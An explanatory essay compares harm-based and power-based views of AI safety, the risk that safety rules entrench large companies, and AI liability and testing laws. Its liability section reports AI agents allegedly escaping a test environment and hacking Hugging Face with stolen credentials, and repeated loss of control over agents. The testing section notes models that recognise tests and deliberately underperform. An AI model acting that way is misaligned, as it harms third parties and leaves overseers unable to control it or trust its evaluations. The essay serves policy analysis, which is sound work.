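# Harm-based and power-based approaches to AI safety: what each targets, what each misses, and whether safety rules entrench large companies

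## What the two framings are and how to tell them apart

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious damage, but people in the field worry about different dangers. Some worry about harms such as a criminal using an AI system to write malicious software, or a system escaping the control of the company that built it. Others worry that a company, a government or a small group could gain so much power by controlling what AI makes possible that nobody else could refuse its demands. Both groups call their concern safety. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls the word a "boundary object", meaning an idea that different groups share but interpret in their own ways. Two people can therefore support the same safety bill for different reasons, even if each would have written a quite different bill.

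Under the harm-based framing, AI safety means preventing or compensating for identifiable injuries with a traceable cause. Suppose an AI model helps someone attack a power grid, and people die in the blackout. An investigator can trace the blackout to the attacker, then to the model, and then to the developer that released it. Both the attacker and the developer could have acted differently, so a government can punish the attacker, make the developer test for this ability before release, or let the victims sue.

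Under the power-based framing, AI safety is a question of who controls AI, who depends on those in control, and who can check them. Suppose that every ministry in a country comes to run on one company's models, which work well and never cause an accident that anyone could investigate. After ten years, the officials who could do the work without the models have retired, and the company can raise its prices, change what the models will do, or cut off a minister it dislikes. Even if it never does any of this, the government can no longer risk a dispute with it. Making the models better behaved would not help much. Pope Leo XIV made this point in a May 2026 encyclical that called for legal frameworks and independent oversight of AI companies. In a passage quoted in PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, he wrote that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined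 by a few".

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. By that definition, the company in the example has gained power without using it. Power becomes concentrated when a growing share of economic, political or military control is held by a few actors whom others cannot check. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* lists the current checks, which include laws, elections and softer limits such as people's access to information. Money and military force are also somewhat spread out, so other powerful actors can push back. AI could weaken several of these checks at once, and each one lost makes the next easier to remove. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay whose author works at OpenAI and Harvard, adds a less obvious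 check, which is a government's reliance on human staff. A government that wants to use the tax office against its opponents needs tax officials, who can leak, blow the whistle or resign, while AI systems in the same jobs would not.

Concentration is not a catastrophe by definition. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, anyone who predicts disaster from it has to explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Spreading AI widely is not automatically safe either, because it is unclear whether anyone can monitor powerful capabilities once many people have them.

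### Accidents, misuse and structure

The distinction dates back at least to 2019, when analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. An accident is harm from a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, and they added a structural perspective. Structural risk arises from incentives and relations among actors rather than from a single accident or misuse. To identify it, they imagine changing one person's behaviour. A less malicious user would have prevented the misuse, and a more careful engineer would have prevented the accident, but changing any one agent leaves a structural risk about as large as before. They compare it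 to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

One of their examples shows how incentives can contribute to an apparent accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A better vision system would not have prevented the death. The three labels describe explanations more than events, and most real cases involve some mixture of bad intent, incompetence and bad incentives.

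A problem can be structural without one side having power over the other, as when two evenly matched states rush out unsafe military AI for fear of each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopoly, because AI may bring increasing returns to scale and so favour big companies, but they list it beside nuclear instability, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. Their contribution to the power-based framing is the more general claim that AI could harm society "even if no accidents take place" and nobody obviously misuses it.

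By 2023 some people had gone much further, arguing that the field's separate worries, from biased software to human extinction, all arise because a handful of companies can make decisions that affect everyone with hardly any oversight. On this view, it makes little difference whether AI systems are crude text predictors or close to superintelligence. In the first case the companies sell unreliable products and other people suffer the errors, and in the second they risk everyone's survival. Either way, the remedy begins with limiting what the companies may decide alone.

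This view is politically attractive because it gives two feuding groups of researchers a common opponent, but it seems incomplete as an account of causes. When a terrorist does harm with a model downloaded and run at home, that harm comes partly from wide access, and splitting the largest AI companies into ten would not prevent it. A defender can answer that some company chose to build and release the model. That is true, but the remedy is then to restrict release, which leaves the most capable models with the companies.

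*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a narrower and probably better case against the harm-based framing, based on how existing law handles AI. Data protection rules give individuals rights to transparency and redress, so the law deals with violations of each person's rights separately. Someone who objects to the way AI concentrates control over data or reorganises public debate has little basis for a legal claim. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues grant that testing regimes modelled on aviation and nuclear power are useful for some risks, but these regimes work only where someone can specify the risk in advance. Concentrated power often becomes visible to the law only after the design choices that produced it have been made.

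In a study of AI policy in Africa, *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) also divide the field, separating "proximate" safety from "structural" safety. Proximate safety covers near-term, fairly tractable risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, algorithmic bias and cybercrime. Structural safety covers longer-term risks that are harder to address: concentrated power, weakened democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and official statements, along with national AI strategies, and found that when African governments discussed safety at all, they focused almost entirely on the proximate kind.

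They say they know of no established distinction of this sort, and theirs matches the one between harm and power only roughly. Their distinction depends partly on time horizon. It also places misaligned AI under structural safety, although a system that escapes its developer's control and hurts people has caused an injury with a traceable origin. And it places surveillance under proximate safety, although surveillance directly affects who can check whose power.

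### Why this is not the quarrel over present-day and extinction risks

The distinction between harm-based and power-based framings differs from the older disagreement between researchers who study present-day problems, such as bias and privacy, and those who study catastrophes, up to human extinction. That disagreement is about how severe the problems are and when they occur, and each framing covers both kinds. The harm-based framing includes a hiring program that rejects qualified women as well as an engineered pandemic. The power-based framing includes a ministry's dependence on one supplier, which could arise with products already on sale, as well as an AI-enabled coup, which would be a catastrophic version of the same loss of control over those in charge.

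People have tried to close the older divide by appealing either to power, as the 2023 argument did, or to harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) takes the second approach. It proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers bias and privacy as well as bioterrorism, and it treats the private concentration of power as one more harm.

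This last step makes the two framings harder to distinguish, because if concentrated power is just another harm, the power-based framing becomes part of the harm-based one. In a loose sense that may be right, since many people would not mind concentrated power if it never left anyone worse off. Some political philosophers would still object, because they consider living at another's mercy a loss of freedom in itself. In practice, the framings still differ on what must happen before anyone may act and on what they may then do. A harm-based rule needs an identifiable injury and a traceable cause, and the ministries have neither. No court could put a figure on their dependence, and laboratory tests of the model would not reveal it.

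Experts asked to rate AI risks have put both harms and the concentration of power near the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's reasons. The five risks rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition among developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Their average scores ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little.

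The experts estimated an 18% chance that power centralization would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 under existing practices, and a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms. With pragmatic countermeasures, the estimates fell to 11% and 12%. These figures are averages of opinion, and the survey's category of power centralization also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18% doesn't measure fear of domination alone.

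### A test with two questions

If most people hold both worries, it is more useful to sort proposals than people. Two questions can do this: would the proposal still serve a purpose if no accident or misuse ever occurred, and would it still serve one if AI capability were evenly spread? This test is meant for comparing the policy cases that follow. None of the works above proposes it, though the question about accidents clearly draws partly on Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

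A measure is harm-based if it would have no purpose in a world without accidents or misuse but would still have one in a world where capability was evenly spread. It is power-based if the reverse is true. A measure that would have a purpose in both worlds serves both aims. The table applies this test to eight kinds of measure. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

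| Measure | Trigger | Target | Remedy | Work to do without accident or misuse? | Work to do if capability were evenly spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | An injury that a court can trace | Whoever caused it | Compensation | No | Yes |
| Evaluations | A new model, often above a size set by law | Dangerous abilities or tendencies | Safeguards and disclosure | Partly | Yes |
| Release approval | A developer's plan to release a model | Models too dangerous to release | Refusal or conditions | No | Yes |
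| Agreements to slow down | A race among developers | Pressure to cut corners | A shared limit on pace | Yes | Yes |
| Withheld models | A developer's judgement that its model is too dangerous | Misuse by outsiders | Access for selected users only | No | No |
| Chip controls | A sale or export of advanced chips | Who can train frontier models | Licences and refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Antitrust | A merger, exclusive deal or dominant position | Market power | Blocked deals, break-ups, rules of conduct | Yes | No |
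| Anti-coup measures | A few people's sole command of powerful AI | Seizure of the state | Shared control and outside oversight | Partly | No |

Liability and antitrust are the easy rows to classify. Nobody sues without injuries, and a competition authority has little to break up when rivals are evenly matched. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) nevertheless groups liability with antitrust, audits and limits on the speed of deployment, as ways to influence who controls AI and with what incentives. The paper has a point, because a company that expects to pay for injuries behaves differently before any occur. But that expectation depends on injuries being possible, so the "no" in the table is still correct.

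Several measures serve both aims. Evaluations test for dangerous abilities and, when the results are public, show outsiders what a company has built, which is worth knowing even if nothing goes wrong. An agreement to slow down would reduce the temptation to skip safety work and give legislatures and courts time to catch up. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes both as much slower than the executive to adapt to AI. Chip controls are a less clear case. Wang reads the American export controls as mostly about competition with China, though they also became a safety measure because they limit the distribution of frontier systems. A "yes" in the column about accidents therefore means only that power is at stake. The measure may spread power or, as with chip controls, help one country hold on to it.

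Withheld models get a no on both of the test's questions, which makes sense because withholding a model is meant to avert harm but depends on unequal capability. A company that keeps a model from the public prevents misuse only while nobody else has one as good. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats this as a general tension between control and distribution, in which restricting access can reduce one danger while amplifying another.

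The test sorts measures by purpose, but a measure's effects can differ from its purpose. Requiring government approval for every release gives the government power over developers, whatever the reason for the requirement. Anti-coup measures are also hard to place, because a coup is a deliberate misuse of AI and a strict reader could therefore answer "no" in the column about accidents. "Partly" seems fairer, because shared control and outside oversight are worth having before anyone plots a coup.

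### Capture, entrenchment and three separate claims

The argument about large companies begins with the gap between purpose and effect. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, 2026) describes two camps. One holds that frontier models are dangerous in the wrong hands and that governments must restrict them. The other holds that talk of danger, sincere or not, is a means of restricting competition. Asawa and Gonzalez think both concerns are legitimate and the choice between them is false. The second camp's accusation is usually called regulatory capture, a term people use loosely.

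Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence produced that outcome. Industry influence is not enough by itself, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have, and neither is a benefit to the industry, because a rule can help companies that never lobbied for it.

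An industry can capture policy by weakening or preventing rules, or its established firms can support strict rules to keep newcomers out. Most commentators on AI have in mind the second kind of capture, an older and narrower model from the economist George Stigler in 1971. The 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about the first. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications for capture in news coverage.

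Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that established companies gain when it becomes harder for rivals to enter the market or grow. A well-meant rule can cause it without capture, by imposing a fixed cost that large firms barely notice but small ones can't afford. Capture doesn't always cause entrenchment either, since newcomers also benefit if the whole industry defeats a safety law.

When someone says that safety rules are a gift to the big AI companies, they may be making one or more of three claims: that the companies want rules that favour them, that the rules do favour them, and that the rules are therefore unjustified. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people move from one to the next without noticing.

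Claims about motive are the easiest to believe, but they settle the least. In the old "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because it closed their legal competitors. The think tank R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains how a self-interested company and a sincere campaigner can support the same bill, but not whether the bill is good. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that frontier companies have the best view of what their models can do and may be arguing in good faith, but that it would be naive to take their advice at face value because they also stand to gain from rules that limit competition.

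To find out whether a rule favours large companies, one has to look at which firms enter the market, leave it and grow after the rule takes effect. A rule that does favour them may still be justified. Aircraft certification is expensive and makes it very hard for a small firm to build airliners, yet hardly anyone wants to abolish it. Showing that a safety rule is unjustified requires weighing the harm it prevents against the competition it removes, and asking whether a less expensive version, perhaps with an exemption for small developers, would protect people as well.

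## Liability for damage caused by AI

Under tort law, someone who suffers damage can sue whoever caused it. Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) to tidy its files, and the agent gets into a hospital's network and deletes patient records, which the hospital spends $2 million restoring. To win an ordinary tort claim against the agent's developer, the hospital must prove that the developer owed it a duty to take reasonable care and breached that duty, perhaps by releasing the agent without testing whether it stayed inside the systems it had permission to use. The hospital must also prove that the breach caused the deletion and that it suffered a loss that courts compensate, here the $2 million.

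Breach and causation are the hard parts to prove in AI cases. Courts have few settled standards for what a careful developer does, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. The developer can also blame the company that gave the AI agent its instructions.

A claim of this kind is a negligence claim, because it depends on carelessness. Under strict liability, a defendant who took every reasonable precaution must still pay for the harm it caused. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives two examples: rubble from a nearby blasting site and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks even when people are careful. Weil thinks developing frontier models is one of these activities, but courts don't have to agree, and claimants often argue both theories. When Florida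 sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in June 2026, its ten counts included both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how developers behave as well as who pays. A developer liable only for negligence has a reason to take the precautions a court would expect, but little reason to go further. Strict liability gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents, including ones a court would not think to ask about, such as postponing a training run.

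Liability fits the harm-based framing more closely than any other instrument, because the injury determines both who may sue and how much the defendant owes. It also shifts the task of predicting what will go wrong from regulators to the developer, which usually knows the model best and has its own money at stake. For roughly this reason, Weil (2024) says in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as an important but subsidiary tool that should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Their doubts are strongest for the largest dangers, where a lawsuit afterwards may be impossible.

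### Putting a price on a near miss

If AI killed a large part of humanity, there might be no court left to award damages, and there would be no defendant able to pay them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases like this, so ordinary liability leaves developers free to ignore most of the danger they create. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, normally to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would have courts award them in near-miss cases, where an AI system did limited damage but the same conduct also risked something far worse.

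Suppose a training run carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $500 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected cost of the accident is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. The catastrophe is a thousand times less likely, but its expected cost is $1 billion. Under ordinary liability, the developer bears the $5 million but almost none of the $1 billion.

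To charge for the risk of catastrophe as well, courts would have to collect that $1 billion per run, on average, from the accidents that do happen. Only one run in a hundred produces an accident, so courts would have to award $100 billion for each one. The developer would therefore owe $500 million in compensation and $100 billion in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation. A developer that expected this would find it worthwhile to spend $500 million on a safeguard that halved both risks. Under ordinary liability, the same safeguard would save it about $2.5 million.

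Nobody can observe the 1 in 100,000 chance used in this calculation. If the true chance is one in a million, the correct award is $10 billion, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the correct award is $1 trillion. A jury would have to choose between these numbers after hearing experts whose estimates differ by at least a factor of 100. Some estimate is probably better than the zero that courts use now, but a judge seems very unlikely to uphold an award that could change a hundredfold depending on which expert the jury believed.

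Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents without preventing the catastrophe. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate "warning shots", the smaller incidents that reveal a larger danger. Weil proposes making the punitive award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test and steals money. Better containment would make both that theft and a much worse escape less likely, so the award should be large. If a chatbot gives someone bad tax advice, correcting the advice does nothing to prevent escapes, so the award should be small or zero. This approach helps, but it requires the jury to estimate one more quantity.

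### Constitutional limits

US law currently limits punitive damages for AI accidents. Most states reserve them for malice, recklessness or something similar, so a developer that had an accident despite reasonable care would owe none. The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the amount. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million award to a car buyer whose actual loss was $4,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation is large, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount.

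In the example, a multiple of nine would allow $4.5 billion in punitive damages. Since the accident happens once in a hundred runs, this adds $45 million to the developer's expected costs, less than a twentieth of the $1 billion that Weil wants it to bear. A multiple of one would add $5 million.

The Court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm a defendant might have caused, which could support Weil's proposal. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. An award of $100 billion would be small compared with a potential loss of $100 trillion. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, who would include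 nearly everyone hurt by an AI catastrophe. If a $100 trillion loss were divided equally among everyone alive, a plaintiff's share would be about $12,000.

So courts probably could not adopt the full proposal on their own. A legislature might have more success by writing the formula into a statute and requiring developers to pay the state the resulting penalty. Companies would then have fair notice of what they might owe, and the lack of such notice was one of the Court's concerns in these cases. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply, and nobody knows how judges would treat a fine for a disaster that did not happen.

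### Companies that cannot pay

Even when the law entitles a victim to damages, the victim can collect only what the defendant can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can lose no more than it owns, so it treats every larger loss as if it were that size, and takes too little care and too many risks.

If a developer worth $50 billion causes the $100 trillion catastrophe, it loses $50 billion and goes bankrupt. At odds of 1 in 100,000, its expected cost is $500,000, while the expected cost to everyone else is $1 billion. Under Weil's punitive damages, the company could not pay the full $100 billion after an accident, but a 1% chance of losing everything would raise its expected cost to $500 million, about half of what it should bear.

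The punitive damages make no difference to a start-up worth $50 million, because compensation for the $500 million accident would already bankrupt it. Strict liability also works less well against such companies. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can motivate careful behaviour at lower levels of wealth than strict liability can, because a defendant who meets the standard of care owes nothing and so has more to gain from meeting it.

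The usual solution is to require companies to buy insurance before they train or release a model. The company then pays for the risk in advance, and the insurer has a reason to inspect its safeguards. Weil's version, presented in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), combines strict liability with insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and reserves punitive damages for uninsurable risks. A small company with a harmless model would need little or no insurance.

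A small company with a dangerous model would need a lot of insurance. To break even, an insurer covering the $100 billion award in the example would have to charge at least $1 billion for each training run, which only a very large company could afford. If the risk really is that large, pricing out the start-up is the right result, because it could build the model only by exposing other people to the risk without paying for it. But insurers have few past AI accidents to learn from, so they would also charge extra for their own uncertainty. That extra charge would be higher for a newcomer than for an established developer with years of test results, which would protect large companies without making anyone safer.

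Insurers can run out of money too. Congress addressed this problem for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. In exchange, the act caps the industry's liability. An AI insurance scheme could easily end in the same bargain, and the cap would leave out the catastrophes that Weil is trying to price. Some states, including California, also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, on the ground that insurance would defeat the purpose of the punishment. Legislatures there would have to change that rule for insurance to cover such awards.

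### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident that fits Weil's idea of a near miss fairly well. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

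Much of the complaint resembles a negligence claim. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed safeguards while experimenting with them, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. The state argues that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

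The state sued OpenAI for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law, rather than for negligence on Hugging Face's behalf. Public nuisance is an old doctrine for conditions that endanger a whole community, such as a polluted river. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business practices, and the state's claim under it relies on OpenAI's assurances that it tested models under strict control. Neither theory requires the state to be a victim. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state also fears future harm from rogue agents, which could interfere with power grids and hospitals.

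Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties. Barmann says the state wants monetary damages as well, but the title of the complaint does not mention them. The penalties may matter less than the court order. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe up to $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once. The total would be much larger if the court counted every misled customer.

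OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Even if every major lab has identified the same challenge, that is a weak defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them.

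Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has also barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on this provision in September, when it sued OpenAI over the same break-in under the state's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A developer can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage, so the provision does not make liability strict.

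Hugging Face is not the plaintiff in either case, which suggests how broadly damage claims can be used when a public official or campaign group brings them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has gone further and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order would be a form of government control over development, imposed by a judge instead of a legislature.

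### The dispute over liability shields

A liability shield is a law that protects a company from some or all damage claims. On 15 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one, because the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he told CNBC the following week that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident and that labs could slow down whenever they liked.

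The labs may not have asked for the liability exemption that Bessent refused. Days earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay urging developers to slow down. The essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). That sounds like an antitrust waiver to let competitors talk to each other, which would not stop an injured person from suing. Bessent had a better case against OpenAI, which had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms involving AI.

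Bessent also told the committee that large labs must not achieve regulatory capture, and he called for more open-source American models. On this view, liability is the safety policy that does not help incumbents. The argument has some merit, but it depends on liability being effective, and under current law liability is least effective for the extinction-level event that Bessent mentioned on CNBC. Refusing to shield AI companies from liability leaves existing law in place, including its limits on punitive damages, and does not solve the problem of bankrupt defendants who cannot pay.

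Several members of Congress want to strengthen that law. On 30 September a bipartisan group of senators argued for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats were preparing further liability bills after winning both chambers in November.

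A law that gives AI companies new duties could also shield them from some liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. If the override covered rules like California's ban on the autonomy defence, claimants might gain a federal duty to rely on but lose some of the state law that helps them win.

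The European Union has dropped a proposed law that would have made claims easier. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, said the withdrawal would benefit only the big technology companies.

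Voss may have exaggerated, because the EU had already revised its older Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. The revised rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They impose strict liability for defective products and give claimants similar help with evidence. However, only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data. Discrimination and invasion of privacy do not count by themselves, though the abandoned directive would have helped people bring some of those claims.

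### Losses that nobody can sue over

Unlike discrimination and loss of privacy, the problems at the centre of the power-based framing often have no identifiable victim. For example, government ministries might come to depend on one company's models after signing every contract willingly and receiving what they paid for. If the company then used its position to win favourable laws, no citizen could show a personal loss, and US law protects most lobbying from lawsuits.

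Surveillance affects particular people, but they still need to show a concrete injury to claim damages in US federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for this because the agency had sent their files to outside businesses. It rejected the same claim from the other 6,332 because nobody outside the agency had seen the false label in their files. A company or government that used AI to build files on millions of people and kept them for later would be in a similar position. It would gain power from being able to use the files, but people usually couldn't claim damages until it used them.

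Weil's proposal would raise damages to account for catastrophes that have not happened, but a case could still begin only after an accident.

### Whether liability favours rich defendants

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) argues that rich companies' main advantage in court is experience. A company that repeatedly faces the same kind of claim can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so published decisions increasingly favour it. An injured person has one case and usually needs the money. A large developer could also survive a $500 million judgment that would close most of its smaller rivals.

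Liability is less likely to entrench large companies than rules with high fixed costs. A developer that harms nobody owes no damages and doesn't need a compliance department to prove it, although it may need a lawyer and an insurance policy. Without compulsory insurance, liability also restrains the largest companies most, because a developer can't lose more than it has. A start-up with $50 million can ignore any damage beyond that amount, while a company worth $50 billion has a thousand times as much to lose. This gives small developers of dangerous models something close to a subsidy. Compulsory insurance would end that subsidy, but it would also bring most of liability's risk of entrenching large companies.

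Claimants who sue a powerful company can also demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and what they find may be useful to legislators and voters. This only works if the company complies. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A state attorney general can ask a judge to compel more, but that is slow and expensive. Most private claimants would run out of money first, unless a law firm agreed to work for a share of the damages. Firms will only do that when there is an injury large enough for the damages to cover the cost of the case.

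## State and EU laws that require testing and disclosure

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules that, unlike damages claims, apply before anyone is injured. The rules require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they look for certain dangers and some of what they find. The rules rely heavily on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm or do it on its own.

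### From a threat scenario to a decision

An evaluation starts with a scenario, such as someone with a biology degree but little laboratory experience using a model to grow a dangerous virus. The developer's staff divide the project into steps and ask biologists where beginners usually fail. The biologists might answer that beginners can easily find instructions but cannot work out why a culture has died. The danger then depends on whether the model can help them work that out.

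To find out, the developer could ask 80 beginners to grow a harmless virus, giving all of them the internet but only half of them the model. Suppose 12 of the 40 with the model succeed, and 4 of the 40 without it. The developer should have decided beforehand what result would put the model in a higher danger level, say a success rate at least twice that of the group without it. Here the rate is three times as high, so the developer has to add the safeguards it assigned to that level. These might include a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, and better security, because a thief who copied the model could remove the filter. Testers then try to get around the safeguards, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

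The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) contains a general version of this procedure. Companies that sign the Code agree to identify a model's risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what a developer's written policy might look like.

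Even a careful trial leaves a lot of doubt. In the example, the model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with only 40 people in each group, the true effect could easily be anywhere from 3 to 37 points. The European Commission therefore lists large samples among the signs of a good evaluation. It also expects developers to consider how much the test differs from the real world, where a terrorist might have more time and motivation than a volunteer.

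If the model helps the beginners, it clearly has the ability, but a failure to help them is harder to interpret. Another user may still get more out of the model with better instructions, extra software or further training, and some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly. In May 2025, Anthropic's tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, so the company released it with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

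*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so two competent developers could test the same model and assign it different danger levels. Better science would help, but the tests would still not show who depends on the developer.

### A veto and four sets of rules

California's legislature first approved a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down completely, a yearly independent audit, and an adequate safety case before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

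A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His objection to judging models by size applies to both bills, so the lighter duties in SB 53 probably mattered more to his decision. A California Assembly analysis calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. Before passing it, legislators also dropped an audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

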